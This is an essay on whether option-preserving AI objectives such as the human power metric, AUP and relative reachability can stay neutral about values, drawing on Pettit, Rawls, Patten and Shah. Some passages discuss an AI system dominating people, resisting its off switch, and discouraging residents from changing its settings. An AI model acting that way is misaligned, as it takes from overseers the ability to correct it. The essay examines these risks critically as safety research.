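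A weaker rule, that nobody's power may fall, allows the lessons but forbids a second ferry, because the current owner would lose his control over the fares. The islanders could reasonably object that he has that control only because nobody else could afford a boat. Defenders of the rule might answer that letting an AI system decide which monopolies deserve to end is more dangerous than one expensive ferry. That is a serious argument about risk if the system is powerful and its judgment is doubtful, but it does not show that the present arrangement is fair.

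Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent changes that most people want to remain possible. Elections transfer power from one party to another, and schools give children abilities that only their parents' generation had. A designer could tell the system to protect the procedures through which power changes hands instead of the current distribution of power. The designer would then have to decide which procedures are legitimate, and people disagree about that, including those who take power in a coup.

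Heitzig and Potham's objective has the opposite tendency. If the system divides a sum of money between two people, and each extra pound adds the same number of bits, the objective favors an equal split. Their alternative, which uses total human power only as a limit, would permit the second ferry if the islanders' gain under the formula were large enough. Since the total counts only people's power, the limit would also allow the AI system's own power to grow.

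### A kind master

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham raise the possibility that an AI system's power is harmless as long as human power rises with it. One argument for this view is that power isn't a fixed quantity for people and machines to divide. A patient is better off with a surgeon who can do things she can't, and few people resent an electricity company for being able to do more than they can. If a system adds one bit to everyone's power and ten bits to its own, forbidding this to keep the gap small would leave everyone with less power.

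The weakness is that the formula measures a person's power by what they could attain if the system follows its expected policy. If a woman can attain 16 goals while the system helps her and only one if it stops, the formula gives her 4 bits of power for as long as the system is expected to help.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this kind of dependence is itself a lack of freedom. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, so he has to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this domination, and he holds that people are free only if others can't interfere with them at will. On this view, an AI system that could withdraw its help or lock the doors would dominate the people it serves even if it never did either.

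Philosophers who measure freedom by what a person can actually do reply that only the likelihood of interference matters, so a very unlikely threat hardly counts. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could rule a village by force but wants only to live alone in the hills. It seems strange to call the villagers unfree because of him.

The adjustment in which the system assumes it may turn hostile follows the second view, since it changes people's power only through their chances of attaining their goals. If the woman's system has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile before she can attain a goal, and she would then fail, her power with ζ at 2 is log₂(16 × 0.99²), or about 3.97 bits instead of 4. The effect is larger over many steps, because people lose everything that depends on the system once it fails. But the adjustment never treats the dependence itself as a loss, so someone who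 agrees with Pettit will think it ignores the main problem.

An AI system that runs transport, schools and medicine is more like the master than the giant, because people can't live without dealing with it. The villagers also know the giant's character, whereas designers have no equally reliable way to know what an AI system will do once nobody can overrule it. Even someone who doesn't accept all of Pettit's theory has reason to worry about domination here if they think the chance of the system turning harmful is uncertain and the loss would be permanent.

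Binding commitments would reduce the problem. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a simple case, with one perfectly rational person who is unsure what the robot will do, the robot does at least as well by committing in advance to the plan it would otherwise have followed, because she can then plan around it. A master bound by published rules is also less threatening than one who can change them at will. But the robot still chooses the terms, and Pettit asks for power to be controlled by the people subject to it.

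People could also lose control without any single system taking it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people could lose money and political influence together. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Counting individual options can miss this kind of loss. Their argument is theoretical, so it can't establish how fast the loss would happen or whether laws could stop it.

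Suppose two parties are evenly matched in an election with millions of voters, and the only goals counted are having one party govern and having the other govern. However any one person votes, each party has an even chance. With ζ = 2, each voter's measured power for these goals is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If an AI system abolishes the election and installs one of the parties, one goal becomes certain and the other impossible, so every voter's measured power rises to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Measuring the power of groups as well could register the voters' collective loss, if the electorate counted as a group.

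Thorstad reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. They could dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them so that they can't build flourishing lives, or disenfranchise them so that they no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization. Bales argues that many forms of disempowerment would not be existential catastrophes. The human power metric protects people mainly against incapacitation. A system could raise everyone's score while dominating them and making their political decisions for them.

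Heitzig and Potham want safety properties, such as accepting correction, to emerge from one objective instead of being separate requirements. Their result about the destroy button is a reason to make at least one of these properties a separate requirement. A designer could require the system to leave its off switch in people's hands whatever the calculation favours. People would sometimes use the switch by mistake and lose help they needed, which would count as a loss under the metric.

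## Whether such an objective can be neutral about values

A town runs an AI system whose objective is to keep residents' options open. An old chapel is empty most of the week, and the system recommends turning it into a hall that anyone can book, because a hall has more possible uses. Religion plays no part in that reasoning, but the recommendation still goes against the small congregation that worships there, whose members believe consecrated ground should not host a boxing club. Nobody asked the residents how the system should count uses.

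The recommendation is neutral in justification if the reasons for it favour no moral view. It is neutral in effect if no moral view fares worse because of it, and neutral in procedure if the people affected settled the contested choices themselves. The town could claim neutrality of justification for its hall, but not neutrality of effect or procedure.

A policy can have a neutral justification and still favor some values over others. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether the majority's religion is true but make it the official one because citizens will then respect the state more. Their reason is about social order, yet most people would call the policy biased. Similarly, a designer may give every state equal weight only because it makes the sum easier to compute. A chapel used only for worship then scores lower than a hall that can be used for boxing,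 bridge and choir practice.

Neutrality in effect, by contrast, is too demanding, because hardly any policy achieves it. Patten notes that legal freedoms make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, since people can leave them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the philosopher John Rawls called this kind of neutrality "undoubtedly impossible". Leaving the chapel alone would not achieve it either, because taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). Patten's definition also compares effects with "an appropriate baseline", so anyone testing for neutrality in effect first has to choose one.

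Patten prefers a different standard, neutrality of treatment, under which a state gives equal help to rival ways of life and accepts that some will do better than others. In his example, a town lets any group book a field for the sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball and too few want cricket to make up a game, but the town has treated both groups alike.

The human power metric applies the same formula to every goal, which seems to meet this standard, but a system that maximizes the total will not help every goal equally. If the same money could let 40 people play softball or 5 people play cricket, the system has reason to spend all of it on softball. Patten's town would offer the field to cricketers on the same terms as softball players, whether or not the cricketers could use it.

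### Rohin Shah's three requirements

Rohin Shah, the first author of the work on inferring preferences from the state of the world, doubts that an impact measure can be objective (independent of human values) and safe (able to stop every catastrophic plan) while still leaving the AI system able to do useful things. He told Turner in an online discussion of AUP that he believed this but had not proved it, and that his argument was not strong enough to convince everyone.

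Any two of the properties are easy to combine, at least in theory. If every action's penalty exceeds the agent's limit, the agent never acts, so the measure is objective and the agent causes no catastrophe. The agent also won't prevent one, which matters if it is driving a car. A penalty of zero is objective and leaves the agent free to be useful. A complete and correct account of human values would make the agent safe and useful, but the measure would then depend on those values.

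Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave an example that shows why all three are hard to combine. In one case, a butterfly flaps its wings, and a year later all the weather on earth is different. In the other, someone deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the world a great deal, but people care much more about the second. A rule based only on physical change would have to either forbid both, which would leave the agent hardly able to act, or permit both, in which case the agent might destroy a city.

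Option-preserving measures do better here because they don't measure physical change. A ruined city leaves people, and probably the agent, less able to pursue most goals, while a reshuffled pattern of ordinary weather leaves them about as able as before. Shah worries that such a measure still differs from human values, so the two will disagree badly about some plan. He tentatively suggested that AUP could not design a robot to care for the elderly while keeping its impact low. If it could, he expected that the penalty would fail to prevent a catastrophe under some other task and plan. Part of his reason was that the robot's design might help people build a dangerous AI system.

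One version of the claim is close to provable. Suppose one people would regard the flooding of their valley as the end of everything they care about, while another badly wants a lake. A measure that uses no information about values gives the flood the same score in both cases. If the designer's limit on that score allows the flood, the first people suffer a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, the second can't have their lake. So no such measure can be both safe and fully useful for every imaginable people.

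A designer only needs a measure that works for humans. Turner claimed that human catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue their goals, while harmless changes don't. If he is right, a measure could work for us without any information about values as input, though its designer would be relying on his claim about what people value. Whether all human catastrophes destroy this ability is partly an empirical question, and we can't settle it with gridworld experiments.

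Turner also warned against claiming too readily that something is impossible. He had worked on AUP for two months, and he thought people easily confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". Shah conceded that his wording had been too loose, and instead asked that anyone proposing an impact measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. That is reasonable, since a measure can easily diverge from people's values even in smaller cases, such as the trench through the grave and the drained marsh.

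In the same discussion, Turner described how AUP might respond to values without being told about them. If an action would horrify people, they are likely to switch the agent off, which would change its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. AUP therefore penalizes the agent for actions that people would punish. Shah replied that the more this effect contributes, the less value-agnostic AUP is. The effect depends on people noticing what the agent has done and being able to switch it off. It also gives the agent no reason to help when people need a large intervention, such as stopping an asteroid.

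Krakovna told AXRP that she "pretty much" agrees with Shah that no useful impact measure can be value-agnostic, but she doesn't think that matters much. As in the exchange about the bucket, she only wants a measure to be easier to specify than human values as a whole. She has suggested that Shah's method may meet this standard, because it learns what to leave alone by examining the room, without instructions from Alice.

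Krakovna is not certain that specifying a measure will be much easier. Unless a designer specifies what matters, a measure might mostly track things nobody cares about, such as heat and the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would ignore them, but it might also fail to perceive poisonous gas in a room. A designer needs to know that people breathe to see why the gas matters and the positions of air molecules don't.

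That is a value judgment only in a very weak sense, because practically every moral view counts mass suffocation as a disaster. A designer who relies on a few judgments like this gives up strict objectivity. If she also aims to prevent most catastrophes instead of all of them, Shah's three properties are no longer incompatible, and she can trade a little of one for more of another. His claim is strongest against a designer who insists on all three in full.

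### Serving every goal equally well

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, calls an optimiser (the part of an AI system that works out how to achieve a given goal) "value-neutral" if it is about equally good at serving every goal in some set. He worries about systems that are much better at goals that are easy to specify, such as raising sales, than at goals that are hard to specify. If everyone used such a system, the easy goals would gradually displace the hard ones.

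Hubinger measures this with a formula adapted from AUP. For each goal y in a set, he takes the value that the optimiser f achieves when it pursues y and subtracts the value of doing nothing:

neutrality = standard deviation of [ V_y(f(y)) − V_y(do nothing) ] over all goals y

The table compares two imaginary optimisers working for a shop, a school and a hospice. The standard deviation measures how far the gains spread around their average, so 0 means that every goal gains the same amount.

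| Optimiser | Gain for the shop | Gain for the school | Gain for the hospice | Average gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | about 3.3 |

AUP averages the size of the changes, so it would not distinguish these two sets of gains. Hubinger's formula does, and for his purpose the second optimiser is worse.

This test is useful, but passing it would not make an option-preserving objective neutral between moral views. An optimiser could be equally good at pursuing any goal, and the town could still give it the goal of maximizing the number of uses for a building. Hubinger's test also needs value judgments. Someone has to choose the set of goals and put the gains on a common scale, which means deciding how much comfort for a dying patient equals a given rise in sales. A commenter noted that if the set includes building perpetual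 motion machines, which is impossible, the gains will be uneven for any optimiser that can do anything else. Hubinger also wants the distribution of resources among goals to stay the same when access to the optimiser is equal. Someone who thinks the present distribution is unjust has no reason to call that neutral.

### Options that some people want closed

Some moral views hold that people should permanently close certain options. Most people today want slavery to be illegal, and many would also make it impossible to bring back. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment to the principle of human dignity. Relative reachability with equal weights counts each state in which slavery exists as much as any other state, so it would penalize an agent for making all of those states unreachable.

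The human power metric would usually count against slavery, because it gives priority to people with little power. But it treats the slaveholder's lost options as a real harm that the gains happen to outweigh. An abolitionist would say that the slaveholder never had a claim to those options, so their loss shouldn't count at all.

Torture is a harder case for these objectives. If a prisoner suffers terribly for an hour and then recovers completely, with no injury or lasting fear, he can still do almost everything he could before. Over any long period he has lost one hour's options, much as he would under a general anaesthetic. Torture is terrible mainly because of the pain, which is not a loss of options.

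Other people believe that some acts are wrong regardless of which options they leave open. A household robot that reads a woman's diary and puts it back has closed none of her options, and if she never finds out, her life goes on as before. Many people would still say the robot wronged her. A designer can add rules against reading diaries, torture and so on. These rules may be good, but each requires the designer to specify a value, which the option-preserving objective was meant to make unnecessary.

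A binding commitment is valuable to some people because it closes options. A woman who takes permanent vows as a nun gives up marriage, property and most careers, and she would not consider it the same vow if she could cancel it at a month's notice. An option-preserving system advising her would have a reason to recommend the cancellable vow. Some commitments also create options, and a good model would include these. For example, a bank lends money for a house because the borrower can't walk away from the debt. The nun's vow may create options too, but she doesn't take it for that reason.

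People can also choose whether to commit themselves. Since 1997, Louisiana has let couples enter a "covenant marriage", which is harder to end than an ordinary one. A system that counted only an engaged couple's present options would count covenant marriage as an additional one, while a system that counted their options later in life would mostly find fewer ways to leave the marriage. The result depends on the system's time horizon, but the couple are deciding whether they want to be bound.

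The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that having more choice can make people worse off even if they choose well. Choosing takes time and effort. Having options also makes people responsible for the ones they turn down, so others can blame or pressure them. Suppose a man is the only possible match for his brother, who needs a kidney, but he doesn't want to donate. Once his family knows that he could, they will keep bringing up his refusal. Some transplant teams protect people in this position by telling relatives only that the person is not a suitable donor.

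In some cases, a careful model would detect the harm an extra option does. A night cashier who can open the safe is worth threatening, so she may be better off without the combination, and a system that predicted robberies would account for this. The human power metric also accounts for the mistakes people make when they have many options. But the reluctant donor isn't making a mistake, and he may still be able to attain nearly all his goals despite his family's disappointment. The metric may therefore fail to capture his loss of the comfort of having had no choice.

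### Things that must never happen once

Turner told the critic who asked about AlphaGo that human goals don't have the form "never lose even once". Another commenter offered a counterexample, the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, including in a computer simulation. Once such suffering has happened, no later recovery satisfies the goal.

Turner agreed that suffering inside simulations would be very bad and that AUP does nothing to prevent it, but he treated it as a separate problem. He doubted that people have the strict goal that extreme suffering should never occur, because humanity failed at that long ago and learning this doesn't make people think the universe is ruined. He thought they want as little of it as possible. The commenter answered that an AI system could cause suffering far worse than anything in history, so there is still something to lose, and that people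 may also want never to be responsible for it.

Turner is probably right about most people and most harms, but some people hold a few goals in the strict form. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty because a court might execute an innocent man doesn't think fifty years of fair trials would make up for such an execution.

Because relative reachability leaves out how a state came about, it can miss such goals. If the suffering leaves no trace in the state description, the agent can still reach every state it could reach before, so its penalty is 0. The designer could add a marker to each state that records whether the event has ever happened. This doubles the number of states, and when the event occurs, the half marked "never" become permanently unreachable. The average loss is 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase in the first example. But if the designer added a marker for whether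 a pigeon has ever landed on the roof, letting the first pigeon land would also give a loss of 0.5. The designer therefore has to decide which events deserve a marker and how much weight to give each one.

### Why people with different morals might still want options

The best defence of option-preserving objectives is that people with very different moral views have a use for options, and that anyone's moral view might be wrong. A missionary, a communist and a property developer all need food, health and a habitable planet, and would need them just as much if they later changed their minds. This defence doesn't claim that the objectives are neutral in every sense.

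Rawls made a similar argument about primary goods, such as rights, freedoms and income. He thought that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own aims would all want more of these goods, since they are useful for almost any aim. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's starting point presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" of a good life, in which the best thing for each person is to pursue their own path unimpeded. In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kis (2002) argues that Rawls's theory needs primary goods to be neutral between people's aims, and that they can't be.

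Someone with a single aim may also want enough means and no more. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* compares such an aim to climbing Piz Palü, a mountain in the Alps. A climber needs boots but has no use for a second pair, because she either reaches the top or doesn't. It warns that treating a whole life this way resembles a saint's attitude to salvation. Few people are like that, but those who are may care most about what happens to the chapel.

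This example is a much stronger objection to maximizing options than to protecting them. The climber has strong reason to want an AI system not to destroy her boots, but no reason to want it to keep adding to her equipment, particularly if it builds a road up the mountain in the process. The defence therefore supports a penalty for destroying widely used means more strongly than it supports an objective of increasing everyone's options.

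We can test the second part of the defence, that options guard against moral error, with a simple model. Suppose a town must either close an option for good or let later residents choose. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth 0. The town should keep the option open if later residents are more likely to choose rightly than the town is now.

| Decision | Chance that closing the option is right | Chance that later residents would choose rightly | Value of closing | Value of keeping open |
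|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demolish the chapel | 60% | 75% | 60 | 75 |
| Make slavery impossible | 99.9% | 95% | 99.9 | 95 |

In the first case, the residents are unsure and can expect to learn something, so they should wait. In the second, keeping the option open mainly gives later residents a chance to make a terrible mistake. Keeping options open protects people against their own errors but exposes them to the errors of whoever chooses next. To judge which danger is greater, the designer has to say how confident she is in a particular moral view. The philosopher Matthew Kramer, whom Garnett quotes, likewise accepts that people err when they judge which freedoms matter, but adds that "very often their judgements prove to be correct".

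The model also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly keeping slavery possible is far worse than wrongly closing it off, the case for closing it off is even stronger. And a person who is certain of her religion sees no benefit in insuring against its being false.

When people need different options, the defence doesn't help the system choose between them. The astronomer and his neighbours all want options, but he needs a dark street and they need a lit one. The general usefulness of options is no reason to prefer either, and the moral uncertainty argument is only a reason to avoid making the choice permanent. Street lights are easy to remove, so that argument gives almost no guidance here.

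Patten makes a more modest claim, that a state can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral, just as a country might stay out of a war between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third. His reason is that everyone should have a fair opportunity to pursue the life they actually want. This reason is weighty, but other values can sometimes outweigh it. It also doesn't cover people whose way of life depends on denying others the same opportunity, because they would be demanding what they refuse to everyone else.

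A designer could follow Patten and say openly that her system values people's ability to direct their own lives. She could then leave out the goal of seeing a neighbour humiliated without ranking all the others. Nagel's objection would have little force against her, because she would not claim to have no values. But someone who thinks that loyalty to a community matters more than individual choice could still rightly say that the system works against his view.

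### Publishing the numbers and letting people set them

If the choices inside these objectives are value judgments, one remedy is for designers to publish them and let the public decide, which aims for a neutral procedure. Publication alone is useful because people can't object to a setting they don't know about. Fisher and colleagues compare eight ways for language models to approximate political neutrality, including telling users about a system's biases. They judge that this makes the system clearer and gives users more control but does not make it fair or safe, since a bias that users know about can still do harm.

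Most people would learn very little from the numbers themselves. Few bus passengers could say whether they want a ζ of 1.1 or 2, where ζ sets how far sure options outweigh uncertain ones. A designer would do better to publish examples of the decisions each setting leads to, such as which of two training schemes the system would recommend to a school-leaver, or whose bus it would divert.

Fisher and colleagues also consider giving each user a system that shares the user's own outlook, which they rate much like disclosure. Personal settings clearly suit some parameters. How often a robot asks its owner to confirm an order mainly affects the owner, so she can choose. But people who live along a river with one dam can't each have their own value of ξ, which sets how much priority the least powerful receive. A landowner who owned the dam could set ξ near zero and leave the village dry.

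People could vote on shared settings. Suppose five residents favour values of ξ of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 5 and 33, and each prefers a setting closer to her own favourite. Then 1, the middle value, beats every other value in a one-on-one majority vote. The resident who wants 33 will be disappointed, but she has had a say. Voting works less well for the weights on particular goals, because the astronomer and the few hundred speakers of the old language, whom equal weights would have protected, would lose every time. A town could protect them by not letting a majority change some weights, but then someone other than the majority has to choose which ones.

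Somebody also has to decide who votes. For the dam, the candidates include the farmers upstream, the villagers downstream, the owner and the company that built the system. The people who will live there in fifty years cannot take part. A vote on who may vote would need its own electorate. Kis describes how Rawls met the same regress. If a fair contract requires fair rules for making it, and people settle those rules by another contract, each contract needs another before it. Rawls stopped the regress by starting from moral judgments that people already hold on reflection, in particular that persons are free and equal. A designer would need a similar starting point, perhaps that everyone whom the system seriously affects should have a say. Many people would accept that principle, but the dam's owner might not.

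Without such an arrangement, the developer decides, and most users will keep the settings they are given even if they can change them.

The system may also oppose a change to ξ. If it pursues human power as measured with ξ at 1, and residents plan to change ξ to 10, it can predict that after the change it will act in ways that score worse by its current measure. This gives it a reason to discourage the change, unless the residents' ability to change ξ adds enough to their power to outweigh the loss. Designers would have to protect that ability separately, as they would the off switch.

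Later votes can't undo every decision the system makes. Residents may vote next year to give rare plants more weight, but if the system has drained the marsh under this year's weights, the orchid that grew there will already be gone. For permanent changes, the system would need to consult people about the decision itself as well as the weights behind it.
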